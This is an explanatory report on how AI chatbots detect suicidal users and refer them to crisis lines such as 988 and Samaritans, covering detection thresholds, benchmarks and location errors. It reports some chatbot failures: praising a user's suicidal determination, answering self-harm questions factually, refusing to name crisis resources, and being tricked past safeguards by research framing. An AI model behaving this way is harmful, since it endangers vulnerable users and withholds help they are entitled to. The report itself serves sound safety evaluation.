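# Handing a distressed user from an AI system to human crisis services

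## Crisis services and why chatbots send people to them

A crisis line connects people in acute distress with trained staff or volunteers by phone, text or online chat. The national line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which switched from a ten-digit number to 988 in July 2022. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, the best-known line is Samaritans. The makers of general-purpose chatbots now routinely refer distressed users to services like these. A referral is any message or screen element that points a user to human help. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT responds to suicidal intent by referring US users to 988, UK users to Samaritans, and everyone else to Find A Helpline, an online directory of crisis lines. Anthropic shows a banner in its chatbot Claude, with services supplied by ThroughLine, a company whose network of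 helplines covers more than 170 countries.

Anthropic says Claude directs people to crisis services because it is no substitute for professional care. OpenAI acknowledged another reason in August 2025: parts of a model's safety training can degrade over a long conversation, so a chatbot that correctly named a hotline early on might, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. People are also already talking to chatbots. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, surveyed US adults under 50 and found that far more of them named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. Some people tell nobody else, so no other person knows enough to suggest a crisis line. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes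 a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding in the chatbot but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

### What happens when someone makes contact

People who call 988 hear a greeting and a menu before they reach a counsellor, according to *988 Frequently Asked Questions* from SAMHSA, the US agency that funds the line. The menu offers separate lines for veterans and Spanish speakers. The network then routes the call to one of more than 200 local centres, or to a national backup if the local centre cannot answer. Texters answer a series of prompts, and chat users fill in a short survey. Anyone building a referral to 988 would do well to go through these steps first, because a frightened user will face them after tapping the button.

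988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide, whatever the reason for the call. Under the accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, they must ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors should ask within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text or chat.

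A yes to the first question leads to a safety assessment, which covers the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability to act on it, and the "buffers" that hold them back. The counsellor and caller then draw up a safety plan together. The plan, ideally written down, covers warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals to turn to, and how to make the surroundings safer. The contact ends with an offer of follow-up. Under Behavioral Health Link's *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025), people who accept should receive at least two further contacts, in which the counsellor reassesses their risk and revises the plan.

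If the counsellor judges that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon, the counsellor must look for the least invasive way to keep them safe. Sending emergency services without consent is a last resort, and a supervisor reviews every such dispatch afterwards. *988 and 911*, a comparison by the National Council, a US mental health association, reports that under 2% of calls need emergency services.

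Samaritans volunteers listen to callers without advising them or making decisions for them, though they may pass on details of specialist organisations, according to Samaritans' *Contact a Samaritan*. They cannot see the caller's number, and they keep what they hear confidential, with listed exceptions such as calling an ambulance for someone who seems incapable of making rational decisions. A chatbot can therefore fairly promise "someone who will help you make a plan" when it refers a user to 988, but not when it refers them to Samaritans.

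Volunteers answer the calls in some places and paid staff do in others. Mishara and colleagues compared the two across 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec and found no significant difference in outcomes. Experience mattered more, with the caller's suicidal urgency rising during 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with over 140 hours of practice, compared with 12.2% of calls taken by less experienced helpers.

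A crisis line helps a caller, usually a stranger, through the next few hours, whereas a therapist treats a known patient over weeks or months. Samaritans tells callers that its volunteers are not trained mental health professionals and may not recognise medical terms, and it restricts people who call 100 times or more in 30 days. A crisis line also differs from an emergency number. A 988 counsellor sees a phone number or an internet address but no precise location, and has to ask the 911 service to trace one. SAMHSA therefore advises calling 911 when a suicide attempt is under way, or when someone has a specific plan, the means, and the intention to act immediately. A chatbot that offers every user the same crisis line sends people in these emergencies to the wrong service.

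### Whether contact helps

Most people seem to feel better at the end of a crisis conversation than at the start. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, including 16 on telephone or text services, which consistently reduced distress or suicidal thoughts in the short term. The exception was a moderated forum where suicidal users talked to one another. Afterwards, 35% felt better and 12% felt worse, which is a reason not to treat peer forums as interchangeable with crisis lines. In the largest survey of the US line's chat service, with 13,130 users, two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end.

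The methods behind these results are weak. Researchers typically ask callers to rate their distress before and after the call, or have trained raters listen in silently and score the change. Few studies have a comparison group. People tend to call at their worst moment, which often passes, so some callers would have calmed down within the hour anyway. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) examined 33 studies and rated 80% at high risk of bias. Many left out the callers in greatest danger. Later follow-up was often limited, and the Quebec researchers had outcome data a week later for only 8.7% of their original sample.

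Hoffberg and colleagues found just two randomised trials, and neither compared calling with not calling. One tested programmes for relatives of suicidal men, but errors and dropout made its results unreliable. The more informative trial, by Gould and colleagues, staggered a training course for counsellors across the US network, and silent monitors rated 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had taken the course. This is decent evidence that what counsellors do changes how callers feel, but it doesn't show how callers would have fared without a crisis line. Presumably nobody has run a trial of that because it would mean turning suicidal people away at random.

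The quality of crisis services has also varied a good deal. Monitors listened to 1,431 US crisis calls in 2003 and 2004 and found that helpers never asked about suicidal thoughts in half of them and fell below minimum standards in 15.6%. 988 counsellors are required to ask everyone about suicidal thoughts, which addresses the first problem if they follow the rule.

Evidence on text-based crisis services matters most here because chatbot users are already typing, but it is easy to interpret too favourably. Spahn and colleagues summarise the results of a Dutch study of 526 crisis chats as positive overall and comparable to those of telephone services. Hoffberg and colleagues report that, in the same study, 20.2% of users seemed to feel better and 33.1% did not, while data on changes in suicidal ambivalence were missing for 64%.

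It is even harder to establish whether crisis lines prevent deaths. In Hong Kong, older people who had used a telephone helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general. Hoffberg and colleagues sensibly attribute this to who calls rather than to any effect of calling. Vishal Patel and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in JAMA in April 2026. Using US death records, they projected how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide from July 2022 to the end of 2024 if 988 had never launched. The projection was 39,901 deaths and the actual number was 35,529, a difference of 11%, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). The gap was 18.2% in the states where answered calls had grown most and 10.6% where they had grown least. Shastri's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*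 (2026) reports that Patel's team also saw a smaller effect among people over 65, who use the line less, and no similar change in England.

These checks indicate that the result is more than a coincidence of timing, but they do not isolate the effect of 988. Ueda-Ballmer told Scientific American that states where more people use the line may also be spending more on suicide prevention generally. The comparison is also with the older ten-digit line, so at most it measures the effect of adding a memorable number, more publicity and about $1.5 billion in federal money to an existing service.

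These findings make a crisis line a reasonable place to send distressed users, because contact brings many callers short-term relief and there is some sign of a larger benefit. But nearly everyone in these studies had decided to make contact. Users prompted by a chatbot may be less willing or have different problems, and only those who follow the referral can benefit.

### How many chatbot users this concerns

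OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the usual figure, an estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share held, about 1.35 million people a week worldwide were having such conversations. For comparison, the US government expects 988 to handle 11 million contacts in a year.

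No newer share seems to have replaced it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, calls such cases rare but gives no number. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the 2025 data in September. Anthropic's account of its safeguards gives no equivalent figure for Claude. Anthropic has separately studied emotional conversations, but that category includes coaching, companionship and relationship advice, so the study provides little information about crises.

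The 0.15% needs careful handling:

- It counts users whose conversations contain explicit signs of planning or intent. Someone who only hints at suicide falls outside it. OpenAI's other figure, 0.05% of messages, does include implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so the two measure different things.
- It depends on an automated detection system, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives in order to catch enough real cases. With events this rare, small errors matter: a system that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a figure of 0.1% by itself.
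- It covers one week. Some people will appear week after week and others once, so nobody can multiply it by 52 to get a yearly total.
- It does not show how many of these people were in immediate danger, already had a therapist, or saw a referral.

Comparisons between companies would be unreliable even if more of them published figures. Anthropic's detection system deliberately flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as real distress, so a novelist writing such a scene could be counted as a case at one company but not at another.

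### Four kinds of handoff

A product can bring human help to a user in four ways, which differ mainly in who has to act next. Suppose a user named Ruth tells a chatbot at one in the morning that she no longer wants to be alive.

In a *cold handoff*, the chatbot gives Ruth contact details and she must get in touch on her own. The number 988 appears on her screen with a button that dials it. If she closes the app instead, nothing more happens.

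In a *warm handoff*, the referring service connects Ruth to a person and stays until that person has taken over. With her agreement, the app opens a chat with a crisis counsellor, passes on what she has written so she does not have to start again, and leaves only once the counsellor has replied. This is easier for Ruth but much harder to provide, because a counsellor has to be free at that moment and the two services have to work together.

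*Operator outreach* means that the AI product's staff contact the user after an alert. The detection system flags Ruth's messages, and an employee reads them, then writes or phones to ask how she is. Ruth has not asked for this and may not have realised that anyone could read what she typed.

A *third-party alert* tells a parent, other relative or chosen contact that a user may be at risk. The app messages Ruth's brother, whom she named in its settings months ago, and asks him to check on her. He knows her and may live nearby, but he may also be the person she least wants to tell. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, launched in May 2026, works this way, and only for users who have set it up beforehand.

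A product can combine these, for example by showing Ruth the number while it alerts her brother. Either the company or a crisis line might go further and request emergency dispatch, in which police, an ambulance or a mobile crisis team go to the person with or without consent.

From the first sign of distress, a handoff runs roughly in this order:

1. The system recognises that the user may need a person.
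2. It finds a service that is open, in the user's language and country, and suited to the problem.
3. It shows the referral and carries on the conversation without driving the user away.
4. The user acts on the referral or ignores it.
5. If the product can do more than display a number, it connects the user directly to someone.
6. If the danger seems serious enough, the company alerts a relative, a chosen contact or the emergency services.

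The company has little control over what happens next. The crisis line needs someone free to answer, legislators decide which of these steps are compulsory, and a court may have to decide who is responsible when one fails.

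## Recognising when a user needs a person

Before a chatbot can refer anyone, some part of the product has to detect that the conversation calls for it. Some cases are clear, but others are hard to judge because people in danger often only hint at it and many users who write about suicide are not in danger.

### How a product decides to refer

The simplest method is to train the chatbot's model to notice distress and mention help in its reply. This needs no additional system, and the model can take account of everything the user has written. But the same model both assesses the danger and writes the answer, so if its safety training weakens over a long conversation, as OpenAI says it can, nothing else in the product catches the mistake.

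Some companies therefore add a classifier, a separate model that reads the conversation and raises an alert when it finds signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that Anthropic uses one to trigger Claude's crisis banner. Meta supplies deployers with a safety model that has a category for suicide and self-harm, and leaves them to decide how to respond to its alerts. Whoever runs a classifier has to set its threshold, the score at which it raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. They also have to choose how much text it reads at a time. A classifier that reads one message at a time can bring up a banner immediately but misses signs that build up over many messages. Those signs can be detected in the finished transcript, but by then the user may have gone.

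The chatbot can also ask directly: "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Crisis counsellors on 988 have to ask everyone this question. Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite clinical evidence that asking does not plant the idea, which developers sometimes worry about, and may even reduce suicidal thoughts. A direct question is the simplest way to clarify a vague signal, but a "no" deserves less trust than a "yes". Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. If clinicians who meet patients in person miss this much risk, a chatbot should keep the crisis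 line on offer after a denial.

A standard questionnaire gives everyone the same questions in the same words. The PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, includes an item on thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself in the past two weeks. The wording is broad, so it picks up many people who are not currently suicidal. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a trial of the mental health chatbot Sona in which clinicians reached and rescreened 22 people who had given a positive answer, and 15 of them answered no to every follow-up question. A questionnaire suits a mental health app at sign-up, where people expect one, but would be out of place in the middle of a conversation about a spreadsheet.

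Finally, a trained person can read the conversation. Human review accounts for context better than a threshold does, but it is slow and expensive. Reviewers also usually see only the conversations a classifier has already flagged, so they can throw out false alarms but can't recover the cases it missed.

### What users say and how to respond

Explicit statements, such as Ruth's message that she no longer wanted to be alive, are much easier to recognise than indirect signs. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which one model, DeepSeek-R1, responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of implicit ones.

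Suppose Ruth had instead asked for help with a work email, and mentioned along the way that she hadn't slept, that she had stopped seeing her friends and that everyone would manage better without her. Plenty of people who are not suicidal say each of these things, so giving her a crisis number after the first would be heavy-handed, but together they justify asking her directly whether she is thinking about suicide.

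A request for information can also be a sign that a user needs a person. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues found in *Between Help and Harm* that models tended to give neutral, factual answers to people who asked about ways to harm themselves, even though the models could label such messages as crises. A builder should therefore check that a risk alert changes the reply itself, not just adds a banner beside it.

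Fiction can lead an AI system to offer crisis help to a user who doesn't need it, or to miss one who does. A novelist writing a suicide scene does not want a hotline number after every paragraph, but some people use a story as cover. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by presenting his questions as a student's research. Fiction and real life can also mix when nobody intends to deceive. Axios' *Study* (2026), a report on how well chatbots identify suicide risk, describes a researcher whose friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, in which Claude predicted how the researcher might react. A reasonable policy is to help with the story, leave out any detail about methods, and step outside the fiction to ask about the user when real people or the user's own circumstances enter it.

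Someone worried about a friend needs different advice: how to ask the friend about suicide, how to persuade them to accept support, and where to find help. Crisis lines such as 988 also take calls from people worried about someone else. Chatbots have sometimes been too cautious with such questions. In a RAND study that Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, ChatGPT declined to answer directly when researchers asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. A chatbot should answer that question, in words that also suit a user who is asking about themselves.

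Clinicians place suicidal risk on a spectrum. Many use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions that lets different services describe severity in the same terms. Peart and colleagues describe a simpler, two-level division from an expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology. Threatening suicide, looking for a way to do it, or talking or writing about death calls for immediate help. Hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood call for contact with a mental health professional. A chatbot could apply this in roughly the following steps.

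| What the user reveals | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Low mood, poor sleep or withdrawal, with no mention of death | Acknowledge it and suggest a doctor or therapist. Ask directly about suicide if the signs accumulate. |
| A wish to be dead, with no plan | Ask about plans and intent. Offer a crisis line and encourage the user to tell someone they trust. |
| Suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent | Put the crisis line first and connect the user if the product can. Encourage them to stay with another person and away from anything they might use. |
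| An attempt under way, or a plan, the means and the intention to act now | Tell the user to call the emergency number immediately. |
| Past thoughts or a past attempt, with no current distress | Ask how things are now. Make sure the user knows where to find help if the thoughts return. |

The risk level should guide only the next reply. People can move towards a crisis and away from it within one conversation, and even a high risk level is a poor predictor of whether any individual will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimating that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A product that stores "high risk" labels on users' accounts will mostly label people who survive, and a "low risk" label could be worse if it makes the system less sensitive to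 later warning signs.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Sensitivity is the share of at-risk conversations that a detection system flags, and specificity is the share of all other conversations that it does not flag. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on a set of expert-labelled dialogues. It flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts, a sensitivity of 100%, and did not flag 307 of the other 309, a specificity of 99.4%.

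The classifier would raise more false alarms than correct flags when few users are at risk, even though these results sound close to perfect. If 0.15% of users in a million conversations are truly at risk, the share that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT users in a week, the classifier would flag all 1,500 at-risk conversations. It would also wrongly flag 2 in every 309 of the remaining 998,500, or about 6,500.

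A test on 309 dialogues cannot measure specificity very precisely. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 97.7%, the bottom of the study's 95% confidence interval, which would more than triple the number of false alarms.

| | Specificity 99.4% (307 of 309) | Specificity 97.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| False alarms | about 6,500 | about 23,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 19% | 6% |

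For half of the alerts to be correct, specificity would have to reach 99.85%. A developer could be reasonably confident of that only after the classifier had processed about 2,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

The inputs are only illustrative. OpenAI's 0.15% is a rough share of weekly users, not of conversations. The 309 comparison dialogues contained no sign of a crisis because the researchers left out the ambiguous ones. Real conversations include many ambiguous cases, such as song lyrics, dark jokes, history essays and grief, so the real specificity is quite likely below 99.4%. With only 58 positive cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 93.8%, which would mean about 90 missed conversations in the million. However, some of the "false" alarms will concern people who are miserable but not suicidal, and a gentle offer of help could still help them.

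Whether one correct alert in five is good enough depends on what happens in response to an alert. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is correct, *F* the harm done by acting on a false one, and *M* the harm prevented by acting on a real one. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A needless banner briefly irritates the user. If showing a banner to a person in danger does 100 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the product should show it whenever the chance of real danger is above about 1%. When even the worse classifier in the table flags a user, the chance is well above that. If the classifier misses someone in danger, they won't see a banner with a crisis line's number, though the chatbot may still give one in its reply.

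When an alert leads to a **phone call**, false alarms also take up staff time. If each alert takes fifteen minutes, the first classifier creates about 2,000 hours of work and the second about 6,100. Anyone who gets a needless call also learns that a stranger has read their conversation. A miss is more serious than with a banner, because the product may have nobody else ready to contact a person who won't ask for help first.

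Failing to send police to a user in danger could lead to a death, but sending them needlessly can also do lasting damage. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospitalisation, and that encounters with police are especially dangerous for some minority groups. A needless visit may teach someone never to disclose again, so a later crisis could be missed. If a needless visit does even a third as much harm as a justified one prevents, the chance of real danger has to exceed 25% to justify sending police, and neither classifier reaches that level.

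Detection should have several stages, with a low threshold for the banner and further checks before anything more intrusive. An automated alert alone should not send police to someone's home. If human reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the 6,500 false alarms and kept every real case, about 70% of the remaining alerts would be correct. Asking the user directly can also rule out some false alarms in seconds.

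### Whether chatbots refer at all

Researchers have also tested whether chatbots offer help when a user's messages plainly call for it. The worst results come from a 2025 study by Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), they sent suicidal messages to 24 chatbots meant for mental health care and five general-purpose ones. They rated 15 of the chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. One chatbot responded to a veiled statement of suicidal intent by praising the user's determination.

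The ratings don't show that many chatbots detected the danger but failed to find the right service, which needs a different fix from failing to detect danger. Of the 29 chatbots, 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention told Scienceline that the test may not represent what real users type.

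Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* and found that chatbots tended to agree with experts about very low and very high risk but could not distinguish the levels in between. In the largest study, which collected 9,000 answers from three chatbots, the chatbots were about as likely to answer a high-risk question directly as a low-risk one, though they refused the very riskiest. The models tested date from 2024.

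Judd and colleagues, from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as a past suicide attempt, hopelessness or a stressful event. The therapists labelled the content of 829 replies from one open model, OLMo-2-32b. The model nearly always expressed empathy and told the user to seek some kind of help, but it named a specific resource in only 41% of replies and invited the user to keep talking in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as the user disclosed more risk factors.

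The 41% does not imply a 59% failure rate, because not every message in the study called for a crisis line. A person who mentions a diagnosis of depression, for example, may not need one. The model named a resource far more often after a disclosed suicide attempt than after an expression of hopelessness. More worryingly, when a conversation opened with a mention of past suicidal thoughts, the model had only a 27% chance of acknowledging the risk in plain words.

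Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often models gave actively harmful replies. They took 2,046 single messages from public mental health datasets, gave each one to five models three times, and had one of the five, gpt-4o-mini, score all the replies, including its own, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Overall, between 0.26% and 2.79% of replies got the lowest score, but about 60% of the messages involved no crisis, which lowered these rates. On messages about self-harm, the rate was 17.5% for grok-4-fast, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and no more than 1.2% for gpt-5-nano. Because the rates differ so much between models, a deployer should test the exact model it plans to use.

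Their study also shows that the labels are uncertain. When four experts sorted 206 messages into types of crisis, they agreed only moderately, and they often disagreed about whether an anxious message counted as a crisis. A detection system trained on one expert's labels would look mediocre when judged against another's.

#### VERA-MH

Spring Health, a mental health company, created VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test for chatbots. One model plays a user with a set level of suicide risk and talks with the chatbot being tested. A second model scores whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it with a question, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and keeps to the limits of an AI.

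Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked the automated judge against clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. That is good enough to compare versions of a product but not to certify one, because the various judge models caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, so outsiders might agree with them less.

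The chatbots generally noticed that something was wrong but often didn't ask about it. Clinicians faulted them for failing to recognise risk in 1.5% of ratings, and for failing to establish whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe in 53%. In 15%, the clinicians found no specific crisis service available around the clock.

Newer models show a similar gap between noticing and acting. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The best model met 88.4% of the clinicians' weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one action the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service, though most of these replies offered some other route to help. The paper's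 figures imply that about 6% of recognised crises ended with a reply that offered no route to a person, and that in about 2% the model never offered one. These failures are much rarer than the 35.3% figure suggests, but 2% of a very large number of users is still many people.

### When the signs build up slowly

Most of these tests use only one or a few messages. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the field, notes that researchers usually send a single scripted prompt and score the answer. Real users often reveal distress gradually, in conversations about something else.

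Peart and colleagues at Oxford designed an experiment to isolate this effect. They worked with three community mental health workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse and agree on a suitable response to each. These responses ranged from mentioning support while finishing the task to stopping the task. Every scenario used the same everyday 21-turn conversation and contained five cues. The researchers either put all five cues in the last message or spread them across the conversation, then compared the final replies.

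GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the cues came together and in 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 68–97% of conversations when the cues came together and in 59–87% when they were spread out. Since the cues were the same each time, the drop must come from how the models handled their arrangement. The Claude results show that developers can avoid most of the drop.

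Other evidence supports this, but less strongly. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer exchanges, nearly all of which had only three user messages. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test in which the company Mpathic ran six models through 300 clinician-designed role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Mpathic found that the models handled explicit suicide risk better than subtler cases. Rein and colleagues also released 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and recorded a violation in 18 of them. These conversations show that one small model can fail under sustained pressure, but not how often it would fail with ordinary users.

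A company that tests only explicit single messages will get a score that overstates how well its system recognises distress. It should also test the same cues scattered through a long, mostly mundane conversation, and give its classifier enough of the history to connect them.

### What simulated users cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, who are only partly convincing. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated the realism of the users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5, and some complained that the users repeated themselves. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of that openness matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. This weakens the test for people who reveal very little, where it needs to be reliable.

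Clinicians who script users' messages themselves may draw on their experience of patients in a consulting room, which may be a poor guide to how people type to a chatbot. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which people who thought they were talking to an automated interviewer were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed sadness more intensely, than people who thought a human was in control. Scripted users also keep going whatever the chatbot replies, whereas a real person might take offence and close the app.

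Many tests also leave out part of the product. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. and Rein et al. sent messages to the models through developer APIs, so their scores don't account for any banner that a separate classifier might have shown in the consumer app. The scores therefore don't show whether such a banner works, and a poor score may understate the help a user would see.

Most test conversations contain a crisis, so a company also can't learn much from them about false alarms. To measure false alarms and find missed cases, it has to examine real conversations, including ones its system did not flag. A random sample is inefficient because, at a rate of 0.15%, 10,000 conversations would contain about 15 real cases. Reviewers will find more by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. The company needs users' consent for these reviews and has to protect what they wrote.

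Simulated users cannot ring a crisis line, so tests that use them don't measure whether a frightened person would act on the reply. A high score means that clinicians, or a model imitating them, approved of the reply.

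## Finding a service that works where the user is

Most crisis lines serve one country, and their numbers often work only there. To refer someone, a chatbot therefore has to establish where they are, then find a service there that is open, offers help in their language and has a means of contact they can manage. Chatbots have often failed at the first step, usually by giving American numbers to people outside the United States.

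### Tests from outside the United States

Robert Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, published by The Verge in December 2025, reports the best-known test. Hart, a journalist in London, told a range of chatbots that he had been struggling and was having thoughts of hurting himself, and asked for a crisis line's number. Of the eleven chatbots whose answers he describes, two gave the right number on the first try.

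| Chatbot | First answer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | UK services | When he used a VPN, they gave services for the country he had set |
| Character.AI, Claude, DeepSeek | US lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about his location | Gave suitable services once he said he was in the UK |
| Earkick, Therachat | A list of US-only numbers | Gave suitable services once he said he was in the UK |
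| Ash | 988 | On a later retest, 988 again, plus a pop-up with UK services |
| Meta AI | Refused to answer | Gave services in Florida when he left out self-harm; on a later retest, local services |
| Grok | Refused, but named an international suicide prevention association | Gave a useful answer once he supplied his location |
| Replika | Changed the subject | Gave UK services when he repeated the request |

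Hart asked the chatbots outright for a crisis line number, but six still failed solely because of location. Claude and Meta AI both gave him American services, even though they could tell him where he was when he asked.

Meta blamed a technical fault, which it said it had fixed. Earkick said its web app defaults to US contacts when it has no location. The maker of Ash said Hart had probably used an earlier version. Character.AI said it was rolling out more changes internationally. Replika's chief executive said the app has safeguards that guide users to crisis lines, but did not comment on Hart's conversation. Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Therachat gave no explanation.

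In this test, one person sent one message from one city. Apart from Hart's rechecks of Meta AI and Ash, nobody seems to have published a repeat of it, and companies have since replaced many of the models. The results are therefore more useful for seeing what can go wrong than for judging which chatbot is safest today.

Other researchers have found the same American default. The chatbots that Pichowicz's team tested in Poland usually gave another country's number first. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* adds that only just over half could give the right emergency number even after the testers had entered their location. The chatbots Hart tested did better once they had his UK location. One possible reason for the difference is that the Polish team tested mostly specialised mental health apps, many of them small. Another is that British numbers probably appear far more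 often than Polish ones in the models' training data.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also often got American contacts, although they ran their tests outside the US. They sent each model only the user's message, with no location, so their result shows which contacts models give by default when the country isn't specified.

A wrong number may do more harm than a short delay. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist who spoke to Hart, said that people in acute distress may be unable to troubleshoot, and may give up or see the useless answer as another reason to feel hopeless. This is a clinical judgement rather than a measured effect, but it is a good reason to treat a wrong number as a safety failure.

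### Working out the country

The product usually needs only the user's country. Knowing the region helps in places such as Quebec, which has its own crisis service. Each of the five main ways to find the user's location sometimes gives the wrong answer.

| Method | What it relies on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The network the user is connecting from | The user has a VPN, is roaming on a foreign SIM, or is using an employer's network that connects to the internet elsewhere |
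| Account country | What the user entered at sign-up, or their payment details | The user has moved or is travelling |
| Device | Time zone, region setting, or precise location if the user allows it | Many countries share a time zone, region settings rarely change on a trip, and precise location requires a permission request |
| Language | The language the user writes in | Many countries share the language, or the user is a migrant or tourist |
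| Asking | The user's own answer | The user ignores the question or leaves |

The IP address is a sensible starting point because it takes no effort from the user and usually reflects where they are. When Hart tested ChatGPT and Gemini, both matched their crisis lines to the country he chose on his VPN. This suggests they can adapt to location, but someone in Istanbul whose VPN connects through Amsterdam would get a Dutch crisis line.

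Location errors are harder to spot when the user is travelling. A roaming phone often sends its data through the home network, so a Spanish tourist in Asia can appear to be in Spain. Her account country and language will also suggest Spain. But her phone's clock will usually have changed to local time, so a mismatch between its time zone and the IP address is an easily checked sign that the apparent location may be wrong.

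A product should never infer a user's location from their language. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and a person writing in English could be almost anywhere. Once the product has the user's country, it can use their language to choose among the services there.

The IP address can be useless for locating a user who reaches a model through another company's app. Suppose a Brazilian meditation app runs on a server in Virginia and sends its users' messages on to a model. The model's developer sees a request from Virginia. Only the deployer can see where the user is, so the deployer has to pass the country to the model or handle the referral itself. A deployer who assumes the developer has taken care of this will probably give Brazilian users American crisis line numbers.

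If the signals agree, the product should immediately show that country's services, name the country, and let the user change it with one tap. If they conflict, it should ask before giving a number. Experts told Hart that a question about location would have been more useful at the start than after an incorrect answer. The question should be "Which country are you in right now?" rather than "Where are you from?", because a traveller might answer the second with their home country. The user's answer should override every automatic signal for the rest of the conversation.

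### Where the numbers come from

Once the product has identified the user's country, it has to give a helpline number that works there. The number can come from the model's training data, a list the deployer writes into the prompt, or a lookup in a helpline directory.

**Recall** is the least reliable. Numbers change after training ends, and a model can invent one that looks plausible. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, an early test of three chatbots, found that all three offered a suicide hotline number but only Bing offered 988. The other two presumably gave the older ten-digit number. That did little harm because the old number still works, but not every crisis line keeps its old number running. *Is ChatGPT Helpful When You’re Having Suicidal Thoughts?*, from the Quebec service Suicide.ca, warns that chatbots sometimes give wrong phone numbers and services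 that do not exist.

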